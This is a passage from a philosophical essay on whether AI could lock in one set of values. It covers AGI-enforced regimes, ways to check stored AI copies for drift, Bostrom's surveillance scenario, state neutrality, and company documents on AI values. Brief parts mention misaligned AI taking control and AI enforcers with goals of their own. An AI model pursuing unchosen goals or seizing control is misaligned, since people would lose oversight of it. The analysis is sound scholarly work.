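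Arguments also need evidence, which may come from people who have broken the law. In 1957 a British government committee led by John Wolfenden recommended legalising private sex between men over 21, and Parliament did so for England and Wales ten years later. Peter Wildeblood, a journalist who had been to prison for homosexual offences, gave evidence to the committee. He could speak openly partly because he had already served his sentence. Gay men whom the police had not caught took a much greater risk if they gave evidence.

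People may be able to experiment legally where regions can make their own laws. Voters in Colorado and Washington State legalised recreational cannabis in 2012, which let other states see the results before deciding for themselves. But cannabis was still illegal under federal law, so even this experiment depended on the federal government choosing not to fully enforce that law.

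## Whether one set of values could become permanent

Laws against homosexuality and cannabis lasted for decades, but the politicians and voters who supported them eventually died, and younger people with other views replaced them. If AI could stop this turnover, PERSISTENCE would be true in its strongest form, because people might never be able to undo a loss of pluralism.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), if developed, would make it technically feasible to lock in values globally for at least millions of years. By AGI, they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Before global value lock-in, as they define it, powerful people and organisations might still end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller range, and it is very unlikely that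 any of them will adopt values from outside it. Finnveden and colleagues only briefly discuss how likely such lock-in is.

### How AGI could preserve a set of values

Suppose the ministry of harmony governed the whole world and wanted its ideal to last forever. It would first need a detailed record of that ideal. It could store an AI that had discussed the ideal at length with officials, including how to apply it to unusual cases. A written text would not be enough, because it could not settle cases that its writers never imagined. The Bible, for example, has too little detail to show what its writers would have thought about dilemmas that new technologies create.

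The ministry would then build AGI systems whose goal was to enforce the ideal. These systems would do the work of soldiers, police, judges and engineers, so that no human could bring down the regime by refusing orders.

The ministry would also keep several copies of the stored AI. Suppose each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of an error in a given piece of data. If the ministry trusts the majority, the chance of a wrong result is about 0.03 per cent with three copies and about 0.001 per cent with five. If the copies were on different continents, no single earthquake could destroy them all.

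Even with perfect storage, a system that governs a changing world has to learn, and what it learns might alter its values. To detect such changes, the ministry could restart the original AI from time to time and ask it whether the newer systems still followed the ideal. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The ministry could also give the same evidence to several copies in different orders and treat any disagreement between them as a warning. If a particular idea kept making the copies disagree, the ministry could keep its systems away from it. According to Finnveden and colleagues, an institution could preserve even an incoherent set of values by preventing progress in philosophy.

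The ministry would also have to stop anyone from overthrowing it. At 2022 prices, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. Finnveden and colleagues expected the price to fall and AGI to make societies much richer, so a regime could afford to have an AI watch every person. They doubt it would need to, because it might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space.

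If its AI soldiers and police were completely loyal, such a regime would have little reason to censor anyone. The strike organiser could say whatever she liked to any number of people, but she could never change how the world was run. Permanent rule would not always cause NARROWING, since some rulers might not care how their subjects lived, but the ministry of harmony would cause it because it wants to preserve a life with fewer quarrels.

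### What this would require

To make its values permanent, a regime must be able to give an AI a chosen goal and be confident that the AI will pursue it. This is the alignment problem, and nobody has fully solved it. Finnveden and colleagues think that a regime with no rivals would face an easier version, because it would need only human-level AI and could spend years testing each system without a competitor overtaking it. They also warn that failure would not bring back ordinary politics, because AI systems with goals that nobody chose could end up in control if people widely deployed AGI without solving the problem.

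The other main assumption is that the regime starts with uncontested military and economic power. Finnveden and colleagues call such a regime a dominant institution, and they think it could keep its position unless it met a powerful alien civilisation. They think their arguments about storing values and defeating rebels are solid, but they are less sure that an AI's values could stay fixed while it learned. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a regime could achieve it by giving up economic growth and new technology.

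MacAskill thinks lock-in could also begin on a smaller scale. One country could have AGI enforce its constitution, and two countries could make a treaty unbreakable by building it into the AI systems of both their armies. If defending territory became much easier than attacking it, each country could keep its own values indefinitely. Different ways of life would still exist, but people who hated the one they were born into might have nowhere to go.

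### Rulers who do not die and citizens who always agree

Death has ended many political programmes. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing might also keep a ruler in power, though the effect may be small. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which estimates that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer without ageing. Dictators also fall to coups, revolts and invasions, so an ageless one would need loyal AI as well to stay in power.

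A regime could also design its citizens. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and he thinks people will probably be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then create a population that sincerely approved of him, so he would not need cameras or informers to find people who might rebel.

Designing citizens in this way would remove most of the signs people now use to recognise oppression. Designed citizens would have none of the hidden opposition Kuran described, so a secret ballot would show as much support for the government as a public parade. Unlike the fishing and herding families in the 100-family country, they would never have wanted to live any other way.

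Parents could produce a milder version of this without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. If so, parents who chose children certain to share their morality could end that progress, even if each couple acted freely and out of love.

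Adults might also make their own values permanent. A religious believer could alter her brain so that no evidence would ever shake her faith, perhaps because her community expected it. Readers who replied to MacAskill's summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, objected that self-modification would speed up change, since many people crave novelty and those who can adapt will outcompete those who cannot. The objection is plausible in a free and competitive society, but it does not apply if the people who make their values permanent already hold all the power.

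AI assistants could slow changes in values long before anyone can redesign a brain. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose assistants learn their values and also influence them. An assistant's picture of its user is always somewhat out of date, so it draws her back towards what she used to think. If one leaves out the influence of friends and random changes of mind, their equations imply that her values will trail behind her changing circumstances by

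v(1 + α/λ) / w

where v is how fast circumstances change, w is how strongly she learns from experience, α is how strongly the assistant influences her, and λ is how quickly it updates its picture of her. If v is 1 and w is 0.1, a person without an assistant is 10 units behind. With an assistant for which α and λ are both 0.1, she is 20 units behind. If the assistant learns ten times more slowly, she is 110 units behind, and if it never learns, she falls further behind for ever.

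Berlin would have disputed the model's assumption that one set of values best suits each group's circumstances. But an assistant could hold people to their old opinions whether or not a best set exists. Tomašev and colleagues recommend assistants that adapt as their users change. Their model doesn't include a government, but a state that supplied everyone's assistant could deliberately choose one that adapts slowly.

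### MacAskill's estimate

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. For example, the expected fall would be one third if events before 2100 had a one-in-three chance of settling how good the future will be and otherwise settled nothing. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking control from people.

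The figure is his judgement. He gives reasons for thinking that lock-in is fairly likely, but he does not calculate the figure from them, and nobody could measure it. It also covers events such as dividing up the resources of space, so it is not the probability that a government will impose one ideal on everyone.

### Whether something would always interrupt it

Permanent values seem unlikely given that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years and no government has kept its values unchanged for even a thousand. MacAskill replies that past change doesn't rule out later permanence, since a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into one slot. Finnveden and colleagues say societies have kept changing because of foreign invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technologies and rebellion. The printing press, for instance, helped Protestantism spread. A world government with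 AI officials would have no foreign enemies, and its officials would not age or rebel. One day there might also be no major inventions left to make.

The comparison with roulette shows that constant change in the past does not guarantee change in the future, but it does not show that societies will stop changing. Friction stops a roulette ball, whereas whatever would stop a society from changing depends on technology that nobody has yet used for this purpose.

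A regime could become permanent in stages. MacAskill describes rulers who are secure for 10 years and use that time to secure another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, the decisive moment could come before anyone has the technology for permanent rule, and it might look like an ordinary extension of emergency powers.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, doubt that any regime would get that far. They point out that no institution in history has been dominant in the sense Finnveden and colleagues require, and argue that the main question is how one could arise. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist partly to stop anyone from gaining such power. Groups that disagree can already bind themselves with contracts and laws of different strengths, so it is unclear why they would prefer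 a bargain they could never revise. Even an AI police force might be unreliable if its members had goals of their own.

Finnveden and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. A world government has been technically possible only for a short time, so its absence is weak evidence about the future. The argument in *Liberalism Forever* also works best if liberal democracies develop AGI first and stay democratic while doing so. It is much less reassuring for people whose government has already weakened its courts and newspapers. Such a regime could try to make its values permanent within its own borders, as MacAskill suggests, and would need only enough strength to keep other countries out.

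MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* argued that AGI could preserve values because software can be copied for ever. In a 2022 review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson replied that immortality guarantees neither power nor stable values. Companies, cities and nations can outlive all their members, he argued, yet their values often change. Software can also last indefinitely, but it changes and "consistently rots". Hanson thought lock-in would require one AI to improve so quickly that it overtook everyone else, which he considered unlikely.

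MacAskill's later essay also covers alliances, treaties and countries that nobody can invade, so it does not depend on a single AI racing ahead. An AGI regime could restart an original copy of its AI to check on later versions, which a company cannot do with its founders. This answers part of Hanson's point about values. It doesn't fully answer his point about rot, because an AI restarted after 500 years might not understand the world it had to judge. A regime could avoid this by stopping the world from changing, but only if it had no rivals who kept improving. Hanson's objection is therefore strong, but much less so if the regime has no competitors.

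An evolutionary psychologist argues in *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* that oppressed people would evolve ways to resist over thousands of generations. On this view, an AI with fixed values would be too rigid to respond, while an AI that could adapt would not keep its original goals. But a system can change its methods without changing its aim, as a chess program does when it learns a new opening. The regime could also edit its subjects' genes much faster than evolution could alter them. Even if evolution always ended such regimes eventually, a hundred human generations take about 2,500 years, so an oppressive regime could outlast every government that exists today.

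Three centuries under one imposed ideal would be enough to end most minority languages and religions, and a later government could not bring them back simply by repealing a law. The argument about millions of years therefore matters less for pluralism than it may seem, because PERSISTENCE requires only a regime that lasts three centuries. Such a regime would still have to solve much of the alignment problem and keep out its rivals, but it would not have to do either perfectly.

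### A constitution that protects pluralism for ever

Suppose every country agreed to a constitution that AGI would enforce forever. Its only purpose would be to prohibit governments, companies and majorities from punishing people for how they live or what they argue for, or from changing people's values without their consent.

This would count as lock-in, because it would rule out every future in which powerful people impose one doctrine by force. But it would not have the effect that makes lock-in frightening, because people could still change their religion, leave a marriage, found a commune or persuade their neighbours. Those who wanted the whole world to share one faith could not force it on others, though they could still live together by choice and try to convert everyone else.

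The danger lies in how the AGI would interpret the founders' rules. If a religious school teaches children that doubt is a sin, the AGI must decide whether this changes their values without consent. It would decide as the founders would have, and founders can be badly wrong. The US Constitution of 1787 required the return of people who had escaped from slavery, and Madison himself enslaved people. If his interpretation had been final and nobody could have amended the text, the Thirteenth Amendment could not have abolished slavery in 1865.

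People writing a constitution today could make an equally serious mistake about AI systems, whose moral status is uncertain. Goldstein and Salib note that if every AI had a vote, whoever could afford the most computing power could create enough voters to win an election. The remedies they consider include permanent limits on the AI share of the vote and a requirement to install basic liberal values in new AIs. Goldstein and Salib are critics of the case for lock-in, yet the second remedy would be a mild form of designing citizens.

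The founders could reduce the danger by allowing amendments. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to resist every kind of change except a few that people endorse, such as changes made through democratic votes or moral reflection. But a majority could then vote to abolish the protections and make its own doctrine permanent. In his 2022 book, MacAskill called this the lock-in paradox, in which people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. In *Viatopia* (2026), he still calls for both a wide range of possible futures and structures that "cannot be easily overturned".

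Germany's constitution handles a similar conflict by barring any amendment that would abandon human dignity or democracy. It also lets the German people adopt a new constitution, though lawyers dispute whether a new one could drop those principles. Human judges enforce the ban, and later generations can argue with them, appoint different ones and reinterpret the words. An AGI that always deferred to its founders would remove that flexibility. If it instead deferred to living people about what the words mean, and refused to compromise only on free speech, free elections and the right to leave, people could discover and correct most of the founders' mistakes.

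Even this version would need an enforcer stronger than any government. Hanson warned that a central power able to limit competition between countries, or to protect a long period of moral reflection, could itself freeze values. Anyone who changed the AGI's goal would gain that power. *Liberalism Forever* adds that keeping options open could require a great deal of coercion. An economy growing 3 per cent a year becomes roughly 360 times larger in 200 years, so a society that wanted to reflect for two centuries before anything important changed would have to forbid even ordinary growth.

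### Commitments with an expiry date

In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. Because AI systems may think much faster than humans, he suggests that the period could also end after a certain amount of computation. He thinks this is most useful when people do not yet know enough to decide well, for example about what rights to give AIs.

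Thomas Jefferson went further in a 1789 letter to Madison, arguing that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. Madison replied that a government that kept expiring would lose public respect and might leave the country with no government between constitutions. Temporary agreements have worked on a smaller scale. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, signed interim agreements in 1964. They began negotiating permanent ones in 1969, and those came into force in 1973. MacAskill reports that the interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

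An expiry date makes a policy harder to keep, because the government has to defend it again, but it does not guarantee a real choice. The US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020. Those votes took place in a country with a free press and opposition parties. If the ministry of harmony had to seek renewal after 20 years, many voters would have grown up with its tutoring program, and the strike organiser's daughter might gladly vote to renew it.

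## Whether a government may promote one view of the good life

An expiry date would limit how long the ministry of harmony could impose its ideal, but would not give it the right to do so. STANDING says no government has the right to impose an ideal on people who reasonably disagree with it. Defenders of state neutrality largely accept this, while perfectionists think a state may help people live in better ways.

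### The case for neutrality

Charles Larmore (1999), in *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism*, gives an argument that he largely shares with Rawls. It has three premises:

1. Reasonable people disagree about the good life, and discussing it more tends to divide them further.
2. A state must be able to justify its use of force to the people it forces. A government that relies on threats alone makes use of a person's fear and ignores her ability to judge whether a rule is right.
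3. A state cannot justify force to reasonable people by appealing to an ideal that they reject.

Larmore concludes that a state's basic principles cannot rest on one contested ideal, even a liberal one. Mill wanted people to examine inherited customs and choose their own way of life, but many people value belonging to a tradition they never chose. A state that taught every pupil to live as Mill recommended would therefore be promoting a contested ideal.

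The second premise is itself a moral claim, which Larmore calls respect for persons. Respect gives people a reason to seek agreement, so he does not base it on agreement. He also thinks the argument applies chiefly to constitutional principles, and that majorities may sometimes appeal to contested ideals in ordinary decisions. A city council could then pay for an opera house because it thinks opera enriches people's lives, which STANDING, as worded, would forbid.

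The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) explains that the exact wording of neutrality matters. If neutrality forbids only contested justifications, the ministry of harmony can get round it by arguing that fewer lawsuits save money. Defenders of neutrality can close this gap by also forbidding the state to favour some acceptable ways of life over others as a means to a neutral end. The ministry could then hire more judges, but it could not teach children that complaining is an illness.

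Perfectionists doubt that respecting people means leaving their opinions alone. They argue that people can change their minds, so a government that openly explains why one way of living is better may be treating them as rational. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum replies that people's doctrines are so deeply part of their search for meaning that when a government disparages a doctrine, it marks the people who hold it as less worthy citizens.

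This reply requires a standard for which views deserve protection. Many popular views will not qualify if people must keep testing them against new evidence. But if any sincere search for meaning is enough, the state must also respect astrology, which has little to do with people's ability to reason. Larmore's argument is therefore more convincing when applied to force than to an official opinion that people are free to ignore.

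### Raz and Chan on helping people live well

The philosopher Joseph Raz defended perfectionism in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), although he later distanced himself from the label, according to his British Academy memoir. He thought a good life in a modern society must be autonomous, and that autonomy requires an adequate range of worthwhile options. There are many good ways to live, and no one can pursue all of them. Some need public support, since an orchestra or a minority-language theatre may close without it.

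Raz set no limit in principle on the moral goals a state may pursue, but he limited the means. In his view, a government may create valuable opportunities and eliminate repugnant ones, but it may use coercion only to prevent harm, including harm to the person it coerces. He argued that coercion subjects one person to another's will, and that prison cuts off good options along with bad ones.

Raz's account also explains what is wrong with teaching all 100 families to love farming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* illustrates Raz's condition of independence with a willing slave, who would freely choose everything his owner orders him to do. The slave may have a worthwhile occupation, but he is not autonomous. Contented farmers whose tastes the state had manipulated would be in a similar position.

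Some critics think that Raz protects liberty too weakly. *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz* (1991) argues that his perfectionism cannot rule out coercive laws on public morality as a matter of principle. *The Limits of Law* points out that many punishments leave people with plenty of options. For example, the English footballer Jermaine Pennant played a top-division match wearing an electronic tag as part of his sentence for drink-driving. A small fine for smoking could also cost a smoker less than a tobacco tax. Raz can still say that any coercion expresses disrespect, but it is harder to see why a small fine would do so when a large tax does not.

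Joseph Chan, a political philosopher from Hong Kong, defends a Confucian version of perfectionism. The virtues it promotes include benevolence, public spirit and a readiness to defer to authority, according to a review of his book *Confucian Perfectionism* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Chan calls his version moderate because officials must justify each policy without relying on the whole Confucian doctrine. For example, Singapore gives housing grants to families who buy a flat with or near their parents. A Christian or an atheist could support this because old people need company and care. Deference to authority is much harder to justify this way to someone who organises strikes.

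Neither philosopher's view does much to justify the ministry of harmony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on perfectionism describes a principle that perfectionists could adopt, under which a state stays neutral between ideals that reason cannot rank. If farming, fishing and herding are all good lives and none is better, a perfectionist government would have no reason to move anyone from one to another. Only a perfectionist who believed that one life was best for everybody could approve of the state's index, and she would still need to justify the means.

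### The Chinese government's case for shared values

China's leaders justify promoting shared values mainly by the need for unity. In December 2013 the Communist Party's General Office issued guidelines on cultivating the core socialist values, the twelve values that Chinese chatbots must now uphold. The guidelines describe a worldwide contest over values and a Chinese public whose thinking has become more diverse and changeable. The office argued that shared values would give people a common basis for working together, strengthen the leading position of Marxism and help people develop fully. It called for schools to teach the values from an early age and for legislators to write them into specific laws. In a speech at Peking University in May 2014, Xi Jinping argued that a country without shared core values cannot move forward.

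Part of this argument is reasonable. Strangers need to trust each other enough to do business, and people who lose in court need to accept the result. Larmore, too, thinks a liberal society depends on a shared moral commitment.

A society may need some shared values without needing all the ones it has. The British judge Patrick Devlin argued against the Wolfenden committee that "invisible bonds of common thought" hold a society together, and that it may use the criminal law to protect them. *The Limits of Law* replies that stricter enforcement of racist laws in South Africa might have prolonged apartheid but would not have given it a right to survive. English society also did not fall apart after Parliament took the committee's advice on homosexuality, which counts against Devlin's argument.

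The Chinese government would therefore have to show that the country needs these particular values. Its defenders can point to the civil wars before 1949, which make the fear of disunity understandable. But a shared doctrine did not prevent conflict during the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, when rival groups fought each other while all claiming loyalty to Mao's teachings. The need for unity may justify teaching people to keep promises and obey courts, but it does not explain why the government must also teach them Marxism.

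### Surveillance as the price of survival

A government could also claim the right to watch everyone on the grounds that everyone's survival depends on it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, some set of inventions will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

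Threats of punishment would not be enough, because a few people would destroy a city whatever happened to them. If one person in a million were like this, there would be about 8,000 in the world. The police would have to stop them before they acted.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" that might do this. Everyone wears around the neck a tag with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what each wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can ask questions or send a drone or the police. He estimates that if the price fell to about $140 per person a year, watching everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. Such a system would take years to build, while instructions for a new weapon might spread in days, so a government that waited for a clear threat to start might be too late.

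Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question and does not say whether the benefits of such surveillance would outweigh its drawbacks. He warns that the surveillance could protect despots or let an intolerant majority control every part of life. Even a system kept on standby could become what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, Brewer (2022) doubts some of Bostrom's assumptions, including how many people want to cause a global catastrophe, and concludes that worldwide surveillance is not currently a good idea. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

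Governments could also use milder measures, such as letting a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of allowing anyone to buy a synthesis machine, and checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories. Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to begin with such measures, but they protect people only against particular dangers. For wider surveillance, he suggests requiring permission from several independent bodies and hiding information that an investigation doesn't need. He leaves open how well this would work in practice.

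Even if Bostrom is right, his argument supports a power to stop acts that almost everyone condemns, such as destroying a city. It does not support promoting one ideal of life, because making people more virtuous would do little to prevent those acts. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to commit them might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because a few people could still do enormous damage.

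Someone who believes in neutrality could accept the surveillance because people of every religion want to survive, but still forbid the ministry from using it against strikes. That restriction may be hard to enforce once the tags exist.

### Whether any state is neutral

Many perfectionists argue that strict neutrality is impossible. Schools must choose which language to teach in and which history to cover. Tax relief for married couples favours marriage, and a law that recognises only two-person marriages makes life harder for people with several spouses. The philosopher George Sher argues that every government shapes people's preferences and incentives without reasoning with them, so doing it deliberately does not reduce their autonomy further.

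Most defenders of neutrality want a law's aims and justification to be neutral, but not necessarily its effects. A new motorway helps commuters more than monks, but the government can justify it without claiming that commuters live better lives. Some familiar laws are not neutral even in this sense, such as a marriage law justified only by a religious ideal of the family.

Sher is right that governments always influence how people live. But a government can avoid favouring one way of life even if it can't be perfectly neutral, just as a judge who can't be perfectly impartial should still refuse bribes. Deliberate influence can also go much further than accidental influence. Roads, taxes and schools often have side effects that push people in different directions, while a ministry with one objective can use them all to push people the same way and adjust them whenever people resist.

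### From funding to removal

A government can promote an ideal by funding it, persuading people to adopt it, penalising those who refuse, or removing the alternatives. In the 100-family country, these methods would have very different effects on a family that wanted to herd.

| Step | What the state does to favour farming | What a herding family can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Gives farmers free seed, paid for by everyone's taxes | Keep herding, but help pay for the seed |
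| Persuading | Advertises farming as the better life | Keep herding and argue back |
| Penalising | Fines families that herd | Keep herding if it can afford the fines |
| Removing | Closes the pastures and the herding school | Take up farming or fishing, or leave the country |

Even funding involves some force, because the state collects taxes from people who dislike what it funds. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* argues that this indirect coercion is morally justifiable. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, objects that the state manipulates people when it deliberately changes the cost of their options, and treats them as unable to judge those options on their merits. Perfectionists reply that everyone makes mistakes, and that a state does not insult its citizens by assuming so. Much depends on the size of the subsidy. A herder who pays a few dollars towards free seed loses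 little, but if the state also gave all the other families free housing, she might have to give up herding.

For the later steps, Larmore and Raz support much the same limit for different reasons. Larmore would object to forcing people to live by an ideal they reasonably reject, and Raz would object to coercing people whose way of life harms nobody. They differ more over worthless options, which Raz would let a state eliminate. Wall argues against Raz in *Autonomy and Options* that some people need access to bad options to have an adequate range of choices.

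STANDING, as worded, is therefore too broad. Neutralists and many perfectionists support a narrower premise, that no government may penalise or remove a reasonable, harmless way of life to promote another. People who think only one way of life is good would still reject it, as would those who think a good enough result can justify force.

### A health campaign, volunteering points and an AI tutor

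A campaign against smoking can involve all four steps, from paying for clinics that help people quit to banning tobacco. In 2022 New Zealand passed a law against ever selling tobacco to anyone born after 2008, then repealed it in 2024 before the ban took effect. The first two steps are easy to defend, because people need working lungs for almost any kind of life. A ban is harder to justify to an adult who knows the risks and smokes anyway. Officials could also stretch the idea of health to cover a whole way of life, for example by calling celibacy or childlessness unhealthy.

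In Meritown, points for volunteering help an ordinary resident get cheaper heating. They resemble funding because she can ignore the offer. But public servants need the points for promotion, so the same rule penalizes those who don't volunteer.

Perfectionists have their own reason to dislike the scheme. Some philosophers argue that an activity improves a person's life only if she values it herself, so someone who visits the sick just to get promoted gains little from it. But a reluctant volunteer may come to care about the people she visits, and they have company either way. A city could keep most of these benefits by offering small rewards and letting residents decide what counts as helping others.

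An AI tutor that teaches one ideology belongs to the second step if families can choose another tutor. If every school must use it, the state has also removed the alternative, and children have little experience to help them judge what they hear. Education includes teaching some values, and few parents would object to a tutor that taught honesty. A state tutor could even argue for the government's ideal if it gave its reasons, presented the best opposing arguments and graded pupils fairly whether or not they agreed.

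The ministry of harmony's tutor did none of this for the strike organiser's daughter. Defenders of neutrality would object that the ministry used public schools to spread a contested ideal. Raz could object that it manipulated the girl, even if harmony is good. The ministry might answer that religious schools also teach one doctrine, but their pupils can meet children from other schools. If every child uses the ministry's tutor, the girl can't meet anyone her age who has learned something else.

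### What AI adds to persuasion and penalties

A critic can read and answer a government poster because everyone sees the same message, but an AI system can privately give each person a different one. It could present harmony to a churchgoer as Christian charity, to a union member as solidarity and to a shopkeeper as good for business. Each might be convinced, but the government would have given no single justification that they could examine together. This matters to neutralists, and to perfectionists who argue that the state may promote an ideal because it explains itself openly.

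The messages may not need to be personal to persuade people. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with chatbots. Tailoring the arguments to the individual had a fairly small effect. Training the models to persuade, or telling them to use many facts, had a larger effect but also tended to make the chatbots less accurate. Each conversation covered one political issue, so the experiments are weak evidence of what a tutor could do over ten years of schooling.

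AI can also turn a penalty into removal without any change in the law. Suppose a herder sells meat at an unlicensed stall 200 days a year, the fine is $100, and inspectors catch her 2 per cent of the time. She can expect to pay about

200 × 0.02 × $100 = $400

a year, which she may treat as a cost of keeping her way of life. If cameras detect every sale and software issues every fine, she will owe

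200 × 1 × $100 = $20,000

and will probably have to stop. Automatic fines may be fairer in one respect, because inspectors can no longer ignore their friends and punish people they dislike. But a legislature that set the fine when inspectors caught few people never decided to put the herder out of business. It could bring her yearly cost back to $400 by cutting the fine to $2.

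## Who should choose the values, and by what procedure

Even if a legislature cuts an automatic fine to $2, somebody still has to decide which conduct deserves a fine. People who accept that a government may promote some values can still object to who chose them and how. Their objection is about legitimacy, meaning an authority's right to make decisions that bind people who disagree. STANDING denies that any government has legitimacy on questions about how to live. One way to test this position is to ask whether anyone else has a better claim to decide those questions.

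Nobody can avoid the choice by building an AI system without values. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, argue that large-scale technologies are never neutral, because they make some outcomes more likely than others. They cite Baron Haussmann's wide boulevards in Paris, which made it easier to move troops and harder to protest. Designers can build far more detailed values into an AI system than into a street.

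### Rulers and experts

Thomas Hobbes, who lived through the English Civil War, thought that subjects should let their sovereign decide even which doctrines people may teach, because otherwise they would fight over doctrine. His argument is strong where everyone needs the same answer, such as which side of the road to drive on, but weaker where households can live by different answers in peace. Rulers also have a personal interest in the choice. The ministry of harmony, for example, counted strikes and angry posts as failures, and ministers can lose their jobs over both.

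Experts may have less to gain, but outsiders find them hard to check. Governments need experts to deal with complicated technology, yet judges, legislators and voters struggle to understand what the experts decide. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, calls this the "capability-accountability trap". Justice John Paul Stevens once admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." US regulators recently took three years to change one number in an air-pollution standard, and published 200 pages to explain it.

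Caputo thinks AI could help outsiders by translating technical material and exposing the assumptions behind a decision. Citizens could then see, for example, how much an agency was willing to spend to prevent one early death. They would still need some way to decide whether that amount was right, and medical knowledge does not give experts a greater right to make that decision.

### The companies that already choose

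Companies have already chosen values for the models they sell. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character that the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. The document, dated 21 January 2026, lists Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors and credits three other people by name, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. In the online version, Anthropic calls it the final authority on the company's vision for Claude and says it plays a crucial role in training. It covers Anthropic's general-access models, but some specialised models do not fully fit it.

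Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgment and character than on fixed rules. In the January version of its constitution for Claude, it asks Claude to act in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept, and to be wary of making the world less diverse. It also tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself. If the training worked perfectly, a government trying to impose one ideal of society could not rely on Claude's help. However, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude does not always behave as intended.

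According to The Decoder, Anthropic asked for comments from outside experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and from earlier Claude models. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Mor, Abend and colleagues object that a document written mainly for Claude is hard for the public to use. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* suggests that Anthropic promise to consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model before any change, and announce publicly when it overrules either of them. That would restrain the company's managers but give the public no more say.

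In *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, Sibarium (2026) criticises the people who shape Claude's values, and the quotation in his title suggests that their views on ethics are part of the problem. But a company ethicist who was certain that morality is objective would have no greater right to choose values for everyone else, and the only difference might be that she was less willing to compromise.

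OpenAI calls its equivalent document the Model Spec. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that any employee can propose changes, dozens have written parts of the text, and people from several departments approve the final version. The Spec ranks instructions by who gives them. OpenAI's hard rules come first, then instructions from businesses that build on its models, then those from users. Defaults, such as a polite tone, apply when nobody has asked for something else. Under the Spec, a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should get one without a lecture. OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own judgment, because the company would then be deciding moral questions for a great many people.

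OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026): faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets that OpenAI removed the sections on loving humanity and being curious, which it had treated as matters of style. He also notes that the hard rules now emphasise not breaking applicable laws more than before. If a country's laws forbid insulting its king, such a rule could let that country's government set some of the model's values.

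Outsiders can check whether a model follows rules more easily than whether it has good character, but a model with good judgment may cope better with cases that nobody foresaw. With either approach, publishing the document that sets out the model's values lets people criticise it, and customers who dislike one company's values can buy from another. This is a reasonable defence of a company that sells a chatbot, but it is much weaker when a school has bought the model, because a pupil there can't switch to a rival.

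Companies have also found it difficult to share the choice of values. Masley quotes an interview in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, described Google's ethics board of nine independent members. Critics campaigned against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and the board collapsed within a week. A company that wants to represent the public has to give influence to people whose opinions many of its staff find offensive.

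### Why counting votes does not settle the matter

Suppose a country has three equal groups, which rank equality (E), liberty (L) and tradition (T) as follows:

- Egalitarians: E > L > T
- Libertarians: L > T > E
- Traditionalists: T > E > L

Egalitarians and traditionalists both prefer equality to liberty, so equality beats liberty in a vote by 2 to 1. Liberty beats tradition, and tradition beats equality, by the same margin. Whichever ideal the government adopts, two-thirds of its citizens would prefer the same alternative.

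If the government holds two votes, with the winner of one going on to the other, the result depends on the order.

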